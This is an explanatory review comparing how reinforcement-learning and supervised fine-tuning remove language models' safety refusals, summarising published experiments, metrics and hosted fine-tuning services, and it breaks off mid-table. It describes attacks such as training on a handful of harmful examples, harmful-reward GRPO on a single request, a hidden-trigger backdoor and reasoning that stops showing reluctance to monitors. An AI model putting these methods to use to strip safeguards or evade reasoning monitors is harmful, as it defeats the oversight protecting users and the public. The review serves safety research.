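# How reinforcement-learning fine-tuning erodes a language model's safety training, compared with supervised fine-tuning

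## How later training can weaken refusals, and how the loss is measured

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each token is selected using probabilities computed from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text, then train it to follow instructions and decline requests that they class as harmful, such as requests for working malware. People who adopt the finished model often train it further on their own data, for their own purposes. This last step, called fine-tuning, can weaken the refusals, sometimes unintentionally. Safety erosion is a fall in refusals of harmful requests, or a rise in harmful answers, after such training.

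Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers disagree about which method does more damage to refusals. Some report that RL removes them more thoroughly than SFT, while others find that RL on mathematics or code leaves them nearly intact where SFT weakens them. The two groups often reward different things and measure harm differently, so their figures are hard to compare without some knowledge of how each method works.

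### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse using much the same methods that other people later use to remove those refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, name two common ones, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Instruction tuning is supervised training on example conversations. In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Meta used both methods on Llama-2-7b-Chat, with repeated rounds of RLHF on safety data.

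Both methods train refusal into the same weights that handle translation and arithmetic, not into a separate list of forbidden topics that later training would leave alone. The model learns to make the opening words of a refusal the most likely continuation after certain kinds of request. Training that changes those weights for any reason can change this tendency too. For example, the objective used to fine-tune a model to tutor schoolchildren has no term for harmful requests, so it neither favours nor penalises the loss of refusals.

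Qi and colleagues suggest two ways in which fine-tuning on harmless data might weaken refusals. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which older behaviour decays as new training overwrites the weights behind it. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. If every request in the dataset gets a willing answer, the model may become more willing to comply in general.

### The experiments of 2023

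The same paper is the usual starting point for work on this subject. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models that had safety training, Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on several datasets each. They used OpenAI's commercial service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received the top grade of 5.

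| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

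The starting rates differ from row to row because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

The harmful examples did not overlap with the test, so the models had generalised from a few cases to harmful requests in general. Safety training had used thousands or millions of data points, yet ten examples undid most of it in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues inferred that current safety training changes a model only fairly superficially. They also wrote ten conversations that contained no harmful content but were designed to make obedience the model's first priority. Fine-tuning on them raised the harmfulness rate by as much as 87 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72 in Llama.

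The lower rows of the table matter more to an ordinary customer. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of everyday instructions, and after a single pass through either, both models answered harmful requests that they had previously refused. Safety was consistently weaker on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than in the other categories. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage. Mixing refusals into the training data reversed only part of it. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, compared with 1.8% before fine-tuning.

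Both models are old and one is small, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would do, but later studies kept the same design. Every run in the table used supervised fine-tuning. Whether RL has the same effect depends on what the two methods optimise.

### What each method optimises

Qi and colleagues write the SFT objective as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises

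−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where sᵢ is the system prompt of the i-th example, uᵢ the user's message, aᵢ the answer to reproduce, and θ the weights at the start. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training raises the supplied tokens one by one. The push on a token's raw score equals one minus the probability that the model already gave it. A token at 0.95 gets a push of 0.05; a token at 0.02 gets 0.98. SFT therefore pulls hardest exactly where the supplied answer departs from what the model would have written, and it pulls towards that answer whether or not the model's own would have served as well.

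RL fine-tuning starts from the model's own answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, divide a round into four stages:

1. Sample: the model writes several answers to one prompt.
2. Score: a reward function gives each answer a number.
3. Compare: the algorithm turns the scores into advantages, which measure how far each answer beats or misses a baseline.
4. Update: the weights shift so that answers with positive advantages become likelier and those with negative advantages rarer.

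The algorithms differ mainly at the third stage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the one that recurs most in the safety literature, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem four times, and a checker gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. If the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1, their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first answer is correct, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rarer in its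 group. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no reward signal.

Other algorithms compute the baseline differently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to estimate it, and REINFORCE++ normalises rewards across the whole batch instead of within one prompt's group. In GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces habits that happen to accompany a correct result.

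Reinforcement fine-tuning needs sampled answers that differ in score, which limits where it can be used. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, warns that the method is useless on a task where the model always gets the lowest or the highest possible score. The same limit applies to refusals. If the reward for compliance is all-or-nothing and the model refuses a request every time it is sampled, all the answers get the same score and GRPO has no compliant answer to reinforce. SFT can still train the model towards a supplied answer that it would practically never have produced. Once a single sampled answer complies, GRPO makes that answer more likely and the refusals sampled with it less likely. A harmful reward (one that scores harmful compliance above refusal) can remove refusals in this way.

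*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifiable reward as a function that returns 1 when the answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. For example, a checker can score answers to math problems this way. Where no such check exists, trainers use a judge model to score answers for tone, usefulness or other qualities they want to improve.

### The KL penalty and on-policy data

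Most descriptions of RL fine-tuning include a brake. Cho and colleagues write the objective as the expected reward minus a penalty:

E[ f(x, Y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here f is the reward for answer Y to prompt x, π is the model being trained, and π_ref is a reference model, usually the model that training started from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take the probability π gives an answer, divide it by the probability π_ref gives the same answer, and average the logarithm of that ratio over answers drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The coefficient β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized.

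A KL penalty discourages the loss of refusals but does not rule it out. Suppose the reference model refuses a prompt 98% of the time, and training lowers this to 50%. If refusal and compliance are the only possible responses, the KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.98) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.02), or about 1.27. If the reward is 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal, the expected reward rises by 0.48. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the penalty is 1.27, which is larger than the gain. With β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.13, so training still favors the change.

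Trainers normally compute the KL divergence on the training prompts. A mathematics dataset contains no harmful requests, so the KL penalty restrains the model's behaviour on such requests only indirectly, by discouraging large changes of any kind. Feng and colleagues list the KL term as optional, and the SFT objective above has no such term.

RL also differs from SFT in where its training text comes from. RL uses on-policy data, which are answers sampled from the current model. SFT usually uses answers written by people or another model, which may differ from the model's own in style, length and attitude as well as content. Because the model was already fairly likely to write the on-policy answers, raising their probability should require smaller changes to the weights. This is one possible reason why RL supposedly erodes safety training less than SFT does; the KL penalty and the choice of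 reward are others.

A study that compares plain SFT with plain RL changes the source of the text, the training signal and often the KL term all at once, but these features can be varied separately. *One Year of Tinker* (2026), in which the company Thinking Machines Lab reviews its own training service, describes self-distillation fine-tuning, where expert demonstrations guide a model as it learns from its own responses. The method shows that on-policy training does not require scoring sampled answers with a task reward. On a test of tool use, which did not measure refusals, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 42.9% before training, 63.2% after ordinary SFT and 70.6% after self-distillation.

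### Counting refusals and harm

Measuring erosion requires a set of harmful requests and a way to judge the answers. Studies often use four public test sets. AdvBench, from Zou and colleagues (2023), includes a list of short harmful instructions, and many studies have scored it by searching each answer for stock refusal phrases. This takes little compute, but it counts a rambling non-answer as compliance and misses refusals that use other wording. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues (2024), covers a broader range of harmful behaviour and comes with a classifier, a model trained to give a yes-or-no verdict on each answer. StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues (2024), also grades how specific and convincing an answer is, so an answer that says "certainly" but adds nothing useful scores low. SORRY-Bench, from Xie and colleagues (2024), spreads its requests over several dozen narrow categories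 and scores only whether the model complied.

Judge models have largely replaced phrase-matching because they can read an answer in context, but automated judges do not all measure the same thing. Qi and colleagues ran the hundred harmful answers from their own training data through three automated moderation tools, which flagged 21%, 17% and 27% of them. Their GPT-4 judge, given the usage policy, gave all hundred the worst grade. Moderation tools are built to detect offensive language more than dangerous help, so they can miss a harmful answer that is calm and well organised.

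Studies define "harmfulness rate" differently. Qi and colleagues use it for the share of answers graded 5 out of 5, while Cho and colleagues use it for the share that HarmBench's classifier marks as harmful. Cho and colleagues also report a separate score from 0 to 4, assigned by another model. Their five sets of requests range from 40 to 1,000 items, and on the smallest set a single changed answer moves the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Comparing models within one study, on the same requests and with the same judge, is much more reliable than comparing results between studies.

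A fixed test can also miss harmful behavior that its prompts don't trigger. Qi and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary refusals and on harmful examples tied to a hidden trigger phrase. It scored 4.2% on the plain test, close to the untouched model's 1.8%, but 63.3% when the trigger phrase was added to the same requests.

A harm score should be reported with a capability score because training can change what a model is able to do as well as what it is willing to do. When Qi and colleagues ran more passes over the Alpaca data, the harmfulness rate did not necessarily rise further. They suspected that overfitting had damaged the model's general ability, including its ability to answer harmful questions. Judged by its harm score alone, such a model might seem safer. A harm score can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is, if the model stops refusing but its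 answers are useless. Feng and colleagues argue that a real attacker wants a model that is both compliant and competent, so they test fine-tuned models on ordinary benchmarks and on harmful tasks that require specialist knowledge. Ordinary benchmarks also help identify models that have low harm scores only because they refuse nearly everything.

### Who can run RL fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, such as Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek, can run either kind of fine-tuning on their own or rented machines, without any provider seeing the data or the reward.

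Hosted services let customers who lack the equipment use RL. In OpenAI's version, the customer writes a grader and uploads prompts, and the platform samples responses, scores them and updates the model. The service supports only o4-mini, and OpenAI is closing it down. According to OpenAI's retirement schedule, *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers can start no new jobs from 6 January 2027. The schedule also retires o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions on 23 October 2026, which would leave the service without a base model more than two months before its formal end.

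Amazon, by contrast, has expanded its reinforcement fine-tuning. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists three supported models: Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite and the open-weight gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B. Bedrock trains them with GRPO, and customers supply the reward as custom code or through a judge model. A sister service, SageMaker AI, supports a wider range. In March 2026 it added open-weight models from 1.5 billion to about 120 billion parameters, with both SFT and RL available (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026).

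Tinker, the fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines Lab, gives customers the most control. The company manages the hardware, while customers write the training loop, the loss and the rewards. They can therefore choose SFT or RL and decide whether to include a KL penalty. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* announcement of December 2025 ended the waiting list, and by October 2026 the service offered models from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, including models far larger than most of those in the published safety studies.

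## The view that reward-based training removes refusals more effectively

Several research groups have concluded that RL fine-tuning with a harmful reward removes refusals more thoroughly than SFT on harmful answers, and is therefore more dangerous. According to these groups, an attacker needs only harmful requests and a way to score replies, not written answers. The trained model then complies more often and more fully than it would after SFT, while remaining about as good at mathematics and general knowledge as before.

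The view rests mainly on results from Feng and colleagues and from *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which both compared the two methods directly. Rosati and colleagues had already found that harmful RL could do more damage than harmful SFT, and Liu and colleagues credit them with the first harmful RL experiments. Other studies show how much a harmful reward can weaken refusals in more models and in a commercial service, but they give little direct evidence on how SFT would have compared.

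### Requests without answers

SFT on harmful data needs harmful answers, and Liu and colleagues note that someone has to write them or get them from a model that no longer refuses. In reinforcement learning that rewards harmful answers, the model being trained writes them itself. Liu and colleagues used 64 requests from 16 categories of harm, and a judge model rated how fully each sampled answer carried out its request. They call this reward "verifiable", although it is a judge model's rating.

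Training on very few requests is enough to remove refusals. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of answers with the worst harm grade rose from 1.8% before training to 89.1% after training on ten requests, and to 96.9% after training on all 64. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) removed most refusals from models in six families by training on a single request.

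Ten harmful examples were enough for SFT in experiments by Qi and colleagues, so needing few examples does not by itself set RL apart. A harmful reward spares the attacker the work of obtaining harmful answers to train on, but it requires a scorer that can tell a harmful answer from a refusal. Feng and colleagues used a model trained on safe and unsafe answers, while Liu and colleagues and Russinovich and colleagues used general-purpose language models as judges. None of them had to build a scorer from scratch, so this trade-off favours the attacker.

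Using RL instead of SFT also changes what a hosted service can inspect. A provider can search an uploaded SFT dataset for harmful answers before training starts, and Feng and colleagues accept that such filtering gives some protection. An RL job contains no answers at that stage. The provider can still read the requests, but a harmful request is weaker evidence of bad intent than a harmful answer, because developers also use harmful requests to train refusals.

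An all-or-nothing reward couldn't train a model that always refuses, because every response would get the same score. The rewards in these studies are graded, so two refusals of the same request can receive different scores. Many of the models also occasionally complied before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, gave harmful answers to about 6% of the requests in StrongREJECT.

### How much further compliance goes

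Feng and colleagues trained three open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, on harmful questions from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions with safe and unsafe answers. The SFT runs used the unsafe answers, while the RL runs used GRPO and only the questions. Both methods ran on the same hardware for roughly the same time. Because SFT is sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, the researchers ran it at low, middle and high rates. They tested the models on HarmBench and StrongREJECT instead of BeaverTails, so that familiarity with the training data would not inflate the scores.

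The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| Training | HarmBench, harmful answers | StrongREJECT, harmful answers | HarmBench, judge's grade (0–10) | GSM8K | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75% | 5.75% | 4.20 | 89.4% | 14.96% |
| SFT, low rate | 22.75% | 30.03% | 5.42 | 87.6% | 30.35% |
| SFT, middle rate | 38.25% | 65.50% | 7.49 | 33.2% | 52.08% |
| SFT, high rate | 44.00% | 68.05% | 6.98 | 49.4% | 11.80% |
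| RL | 45.00% | 78.59% | 9.00 | 89.2% | 65.34% |

A small classifier produced the percentages of harmful answers, and a larger judge model gave the grades. GSM8K is a set of school-level math problems. Feng and colleagues created WMDP-evil by rewording the questions in an existing benchmark of hazardous expert knowledge to make the malicious purpose explicit.

On StrongREJECT, RL leads the most harmful SFT run by 10.5 points, or about 33 answers out of 313. On HarmBench the lead is only one point, or four answers out of 400, and Feng and colleagues give no margin of error for it. The larger judge still scored the RL-trained model higher, at 9.00 against 6.98. That could mean that the two models complied about equally often but the RL-trained model's answers were more useful. However, the same judge gave the untouched model 4.20 on HarmBench, where the classifier had marked fewer than 8% of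 its answers as harmful, so the judge's and classifier's results also differ outside this comparison.

The gaps are clearer for the other two models. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the highest SFT figures were 39.75% on HarmBench and 65.18% on StrongREJECT, against 45.75% and 72.52% for RL. For Ministral-8B-Instruct, they were 43.75% and 70.93%, against 56.50% and 83.71% for RL. The result does not depend on GRPO. Feng and colleagues repeated the RL attack with PPO, REINFORCE++ and RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. On StrongREJECT, every algorithm beat the best SFT run on every model. The same was true on HarmBench, except that PPO took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 42.75%, slightly below SFT's 44.00%.

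The scoring may have favoured RL. The classifier comes from the same research project as the BeaverTails questions, and the reward model was trained on the same general kind of data, questions paired with safe or unsafe answers. An RL-trained model could have learned features that raise both scores without making its answers more harmful. Feng and colleagues report two results that partly address this concern. The larger judge, a different kind of model, also ranked RL first. In a test on 480 human-labelled answers, the classifier agreed with people more closely than a well-known moderation model did.

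The paper's description of its data is inconsistent. The main text gives 4,000 questions for RL and says SFT used the same dataset with answers attached, but an appendix gives 15,000 question-and-answer pairs for SFT. If the appendix is right, the comparison holds computing time roughly equal but not the number of examples, and SFT fell short on harm despite having almost four times as much data.

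Liu and colleagues used the same 64 requests to train five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with each method. The answers for SFT came from another model, which may have put SFT at a disadvantage. They tested the resulting models on AdvBench and on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests from the work of Qi and colleagues. A judge model that had played no part in the reward graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Because SFT's harmfulness peaked early and then fell as the model overfitted, they evaluated each method at the point in training where it was most harmful.

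| Model | Harm before (HEx-PHI / AdvBench) | After SFT | After RL | Accuracy on ordinary tasks: before, SFT, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.0% / 0.6% | 79.3% / 89.2% | 94.7% / 99.0% | 78.3%, 66.1%, 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.7% / 5.6% | 82.0% / 92.3% | 96.0% / 99.6% | 81.0%, 67.4%, 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.0% / 0.0% | 74.7% / 84.6% | 92.3% / 97.3% | 87.9%, 87.7%, 88.4% |
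| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33.7% / 24.4% | 80.7% / 88.3% | 93.3% / 99.6% | 74.3%, 82.8%, 82.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.0% / 0.8% | 83.0% / 96.4% | 89.7% / 98.5% | 88.5%, 88.5%, 88.9% |

RL scored higher than SFT on every model and both tests, averaging 96% against about 85%. Much of that gap comes from counting only the worst grade. The average grade was about 4.8 out of 5 after SFT and 4.9 after RL, so both methods had removed nearly all refusals. According to Liu and colleagues, the remaining difference was that models trained with SFT often kept their disclaimers or avoided a direct answer even while producing harmful text, whereas models trained with RL treated the request as routine. An answer with a disclaimer can still be dangerous even if it doesn't receive the worst grade.

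They also changed parts of the attack to see whether the result depended on them. The success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 93.7% instead of 96.9% when a different judge model supplied the reward. A KL penalty gave little protection, with the rate still at 87% or 94% depending on how they applied it. The attack was less effective on Qwen3-8B because that model writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the reward covered only the final answer, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with reasoning switched on and 92% with it switched off. The figures for Qwen3-8B in the table come from a stronger version of the attack.

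### Whether the model's abilities survive

Feng and colleagues found that SFT and RL differed most in how much ability the models kept. After SFT at the low rate, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still scored 87.6% on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, but gave harmful answers to only 30% of StrongREJECT prompts. At the middle and high rates, its harm scores roughly doubled, but its GSM8K score fell to 33.2% and 49.4% respectively. RL produced higher harm scores than any of these runs and left the GSM8K score almost unchanged at 89.2%. Feng and colleagues conclude that SFT has a strict trade-off between removing refusals and preserving ability, and that RL avoids it.

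Part of the loss under SFT may come from a change in how the model answers rather than in what it can work out. At the middle rate, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 33.2% on GSM8K but 61.0% on MATH, which has harder, competition-style problems. A model that could no longer do arithmetic would be unlikely to score higher on the harder set. Perhaps SFT on conversational answers trained it to answer easy problems without showing the working, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

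The WMDP-evil results are more informative because they reflect both willingness to answer and knowledge. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered about 15% of the questions correctly, presumably because it refused most of them. After SFT at the high rate, it scored only 11.8%, even though it now gave harmful answers to two thirds of StrongREJECT. It had stopped refusing, but its answers to expert questions were mostly wrong. After RL it scored 65.3%, compared with 52.1% for the best SFT run. The gap was wider for Ministral-8B-Instruct, which scored 50.1% after RL and 29.8% after the best SFT run.

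Ministral also fits the strict trade-off least well. At the low rate, SFT raised its share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 20% to 69%, while its GSM8K score rose from 73.0% to 74.2%. It lost a few points on MATH and on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but far fewer than the Qwen models lost. RL still scored higher on both StrongREJECT (83.7%) and GSM8K (75.0%). The size of SFT's disadvantage therefore depends heavily on the model.

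The result may also depend on the training settings. For the Qwen models, the low learning rate preserved ability but left many refusals in place, while the middle rate removed most refusals but badly damaged performance on GSM8K. Feng and colleagues report no full fine-tuning run between the two, where a careful attacker would look for a better compromise. The quantity of data may matter as well. If SFT really made two passes over 15,000 harmful pairs, as the appendix states, it used far more data than the attacks of Qi and colleagues, which used a hundred examples or fewer. Training on less data might have preserved more ability. Feng and colleagues also repeated the comparison with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed. LoRA reduced both forgetting and learning, but SFT still learned more only by forgetting more, and RL still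 balanced the two better.

Liu and colleagues' accuracy results support a milder version of the claim. On a mixture of classification and mathematics tasks, SFT lowered the two Llama models' accuracy by 12 and 14 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B lost almost nothing under SFT, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained more than eight points under either method. RL also lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy, by almost six points. On open-ended conversation, which a judge model scored from 1 to 10, no model's score changed by more than about a third of a point under either method.

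Russinovich and colleagues ran the widest survey of how well models keep their abilities after training with a harmful reward, testing fifteen models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on six ordinary benchmarks. They compared RL with two methods that edit a model directly, but not with SFT. Abliteration removes a direction associated with refusing from the model's internal activations, and TwinBreak prunes the weights that seem to matter most for safety. They multiplied each model's harm rate by the fraction of its ordinary performance that it kept, so that a method could not score well by breaking the model. On this combined measure, RL on a full set of harmful requests averaged 81% and RL on the single request 79%, while abliteration averaged 69% and TwinBreak 58%.

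Those averages somewhat overstate RL's advantage. Russinovich and colleagues used abliterated models that other people had published, some of which were badly damaged. Both abliterated 14-billion-parameter Ministral models scored about 24% on MMLU, a four-option test on which guessing yields 25%. On less damaged models, abliteration sometimes matched or beat RL. The abliterated Qwen3-14B gave more harmful answers than either RL version on most of the tests and still scored 92.7% on GSM8K.

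The averages also hide losses in individual models. After training on the single request, most models stayed within a few points of their original scores on most benchmarks, and a few scores rose. But Qwen3-14B fell from 92.1% to 70.6% on GSM8K, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 58.6% to 25.0% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. With the full set of requests, the same two models scored 91.2% and 54.5%, so these losses seem to come from training repeatedly on one request, not from the harmful reward itself. The typical RL run in these studies leaves the model's abilities largely intact, but an attacker who used as little data as possible would sometimes damage them.

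### Spread to other kinds of harm

The single request that Russinovich and colleagues used was mild by the standards of safety tests and belonged to one category of harm, but the effect spread to other categories. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, complied with 13% of the requests in SORRY-Bench before training and 93% afterwards. Its compliance rate after training was at least 60% in each of the 44 categories, many of which had started at zero. On a sample of HarmBench requests, it went from refusing all of them to answering 96%. Russinovich and colleagues infer that the training weakened something that refusals of all kinds share, rather than teaching the model exceptions one topic at a time.

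Qi and colleagues found that the effects of SFT also spread beyond the requests used in training. The Microsoft results cannot establish that the effects of RL spread further, because there was no SFT run on the same single request. They do show that a provider cannot judge the risk of an RL job by how severe its requests are.

After training on the single request, the models complied with more requests than they answered usefully. GPT-OSS-20B reached 93.7% on AdvBench but 45.7% on StrongREJECT, which also grades the quality of answers. Across the fifteen models, scores ranged from about 78% to 97% on AdvBench and from about 46% to 72% on StrongREJECT. Some of this difference must come from the tests' different requests and evaluators. Still, a compliance rate above 90% does not necessarily mean that the model would give real help on that share of requests.

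Russinovich and colleagues also applied the method to an image generator with safety training, where the effect spread much less from one category of harmful content to others. Training on sexual requests raised the rate of harmful images in that category from 56% to nearly 90%, but the rises for violent and disturbing images were smaller and less consistent. The researchers suggest that a language model has already learned the relevant information in its early training and only has to stop refusing, whereas an image generator may never have learned to draw some of the forbidden content. If so, broad spread depends on what the model has already learned and is not a general property of reward-based training.

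### A commercial service and larger models

All the attacks so far ran on hardware that the researchers controlled. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, tried one through a commercial RL service. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on harmful questions from BeaverTails with a reward for harmful answers. A judge model then scored the result on three sets of requests:

| Test | Harm score before | Harm score after |
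|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5.34 | 53.00 |
| AdvBench | 0.17 | 67.69 |
| HarmBench | 0.25 | 79.20 |

These are average scores from the judge, not shares of harmful answers, so they cannot be compared directly with the Microsoft percentages for the same model. Still, two groups working separately have now removed most of GPT-OSS-20B's refusals with RL. The increase was smallest on BeaverTails, the source of the training questions, which is evidence that the model had not merely memorised how to answer one dataset. Huang and colleagues also found that the model would help with a type of software attack that they could not find in the training questions.

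They were surprised that the model's reasoning changed too. GPT-OSS-20B writes a chain of thought before its final answer. Although the reward model scored only the final answers, the reasoning shifted from working towards a refusal to planning how to comply. A possible explanation is that GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, so if the reasoning is part of the sample, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a high-scoring answer. After such training, someone monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of reluctance could not count on finding any. However, the evidence for this change is a worked example, not a count over many answers.

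The service experiment compares the model only with its earlier version, so it doesn't show whether SFT through the same provider would have done less damage. It does show that the attack works without control over the sampling or the updates. In the same paper, Huang and colleagues propose a defence for providers. They tested it on a training system they built themselves, using a training job in which a minority of the requests were harmful and the rest were ordinary.

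Without the defence, the harm score after training was 37.1 for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, 13.9 for a 4-billion one and 11.2 for an 8-billion one, while all three learned the ordinary task almost perfectly. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models may be more robust. The evidence for this is thin, because the range of sizes is narrow, most of the training was harmless, and GPT-OSS-20B, which is larger than any of them, lost most of its refusals when the training data consisted of harmful questions. In these tests the same judge model supplied both the reward and the final score, so a model could have raised its score by learning the quirks of that judge's scoring.

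The main gap in the evidence for this view is the lack of tests on larger models. Liu and colleagues tested only open models, mostly of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They list this as a limitation and do not claim that their results carry over to larger or closed models. Feng and colleagues' main comparison of the two methods used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in the Microsoft study has about 20 billion.

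OpenAI has published work on a larger model, gpt-oss, which it tested before releasing it in 2025 to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues used RL to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology, where it trained with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it trained on hacking challenges. They call this malicious fine-tuning. The resulting model still performed below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. This finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

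Feng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both cite the study as a sign that developers take harmful RL seriously. It supports them on one point, which is that OpenAI chose RL when it wanted to estimate the worst an attacker could do. But Wallace and colleagues set out to measure how much dangerous ability training could add, not how RL and SFT differ in removing refusals. Their result also gives some reason for less alarm, at least for that model in 2025, because even well-resourced RL did not raise its dangerous ability above that of a closed model that OpenAI already considered acceptable to deploy.

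## The view that reward-based training on checkable tasks spares refusals

When the reward depends only on a correct mathematical answer or working code, the model gets no reward for helping with a harmful request. Some researchers therefore expect RL on such tasks to improve the model's skill without weakening its refusals. They expect SFT for the same skills to weaken refusals even when every training example is harmless, as it did in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

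The main evidence comes from a November 2025 study by Cho and colleagues at Duke University and Amazon. They report that RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) kept models as safe as before, while SFT made them much more harmful. They also prove that RLVR leaves safety unchanged if an answer's success is statistically independent of its safety. However, their results for individual models support a weaker claim than the average does. RLVR made models with safety training slightly more harmful, while SFT made them much more harmful.

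### Eight models before and after training

Cho and colleagues compared eight fine-tuned models with the models they started from, all from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Six had been trained with RLVR, five on mathematics and one on code. The researchers trained three of these six themselves and took the rest from other groups. Other groups also made the two SFT models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to reproduce long worked solutions.

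Every model answered 1,418 harmful requests from five sets. I-BeaverTails has 1,000 requests covering many kinds of harm, I-CoNa has 178 for hate speech, I-Controversial has 40 on divisive subjects such as immigration, I-PhysicalSafety has 100 that could lead to injury, and Q-Harm has 100 general harmful questions. For each request, the researchers subtracted the harm in the starting model's answer from the harm in the fine-tuned model's answer. Pairing the answers keeps differences between requests from obscuring the effect of training.

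They then pooled the differences for each method:

| Method | Change in harmfulness rate (95% interval) | Change in harm score, 0–4 scale (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | −3.2 points (−4.1 to −2.3) | −0.019 (−0.040 to 0.006) |
| SFT | +24.75 points (22.7 to 26.7) | +0.828 (0.784 to 0.871) |

The statistical tests could detect only an increase in harm. Harm clearly increased after SFT, with p-values below 0.001. For RLVR, the p-values were 0.97 for the score and 1.00 for the rate, so the pooled data showed no sign of an increase.

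Cho and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm, model size or task domain used in RLVR changed the result. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO lowered the average harm score by about 0.04 and REINFORCE++ by about 0.09. Mathematics training raised the score by about 0.09 on the 7B instruct model and 0.19 on the 32B one. Code training lowered the score by about 0.21 on the 7B instruct model. Cho and colleagues regard all these differences as slight, and they are small on a scale from 0 to 4.

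However, each of the three comparisons changed more than one thing. The 32B run's KL penalty was ten times as heavy as the 7B run's, which could have prevented a larger increase in harm. The code model and the GRPO version of the mathematics model came from other groups, which used their own training recipes. The researchers also used early stopping in all their own runs, so the results are weak evidence of what longer training would do.

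### The runs behind the average

Cho and colleagues publish a harmfulness rate for every model on every set. Averaging each run's rates, weighted by set size, gives one figure per run, and the mean of those figures matches the pooled results to within a tenth of a point.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | After | Change in points |
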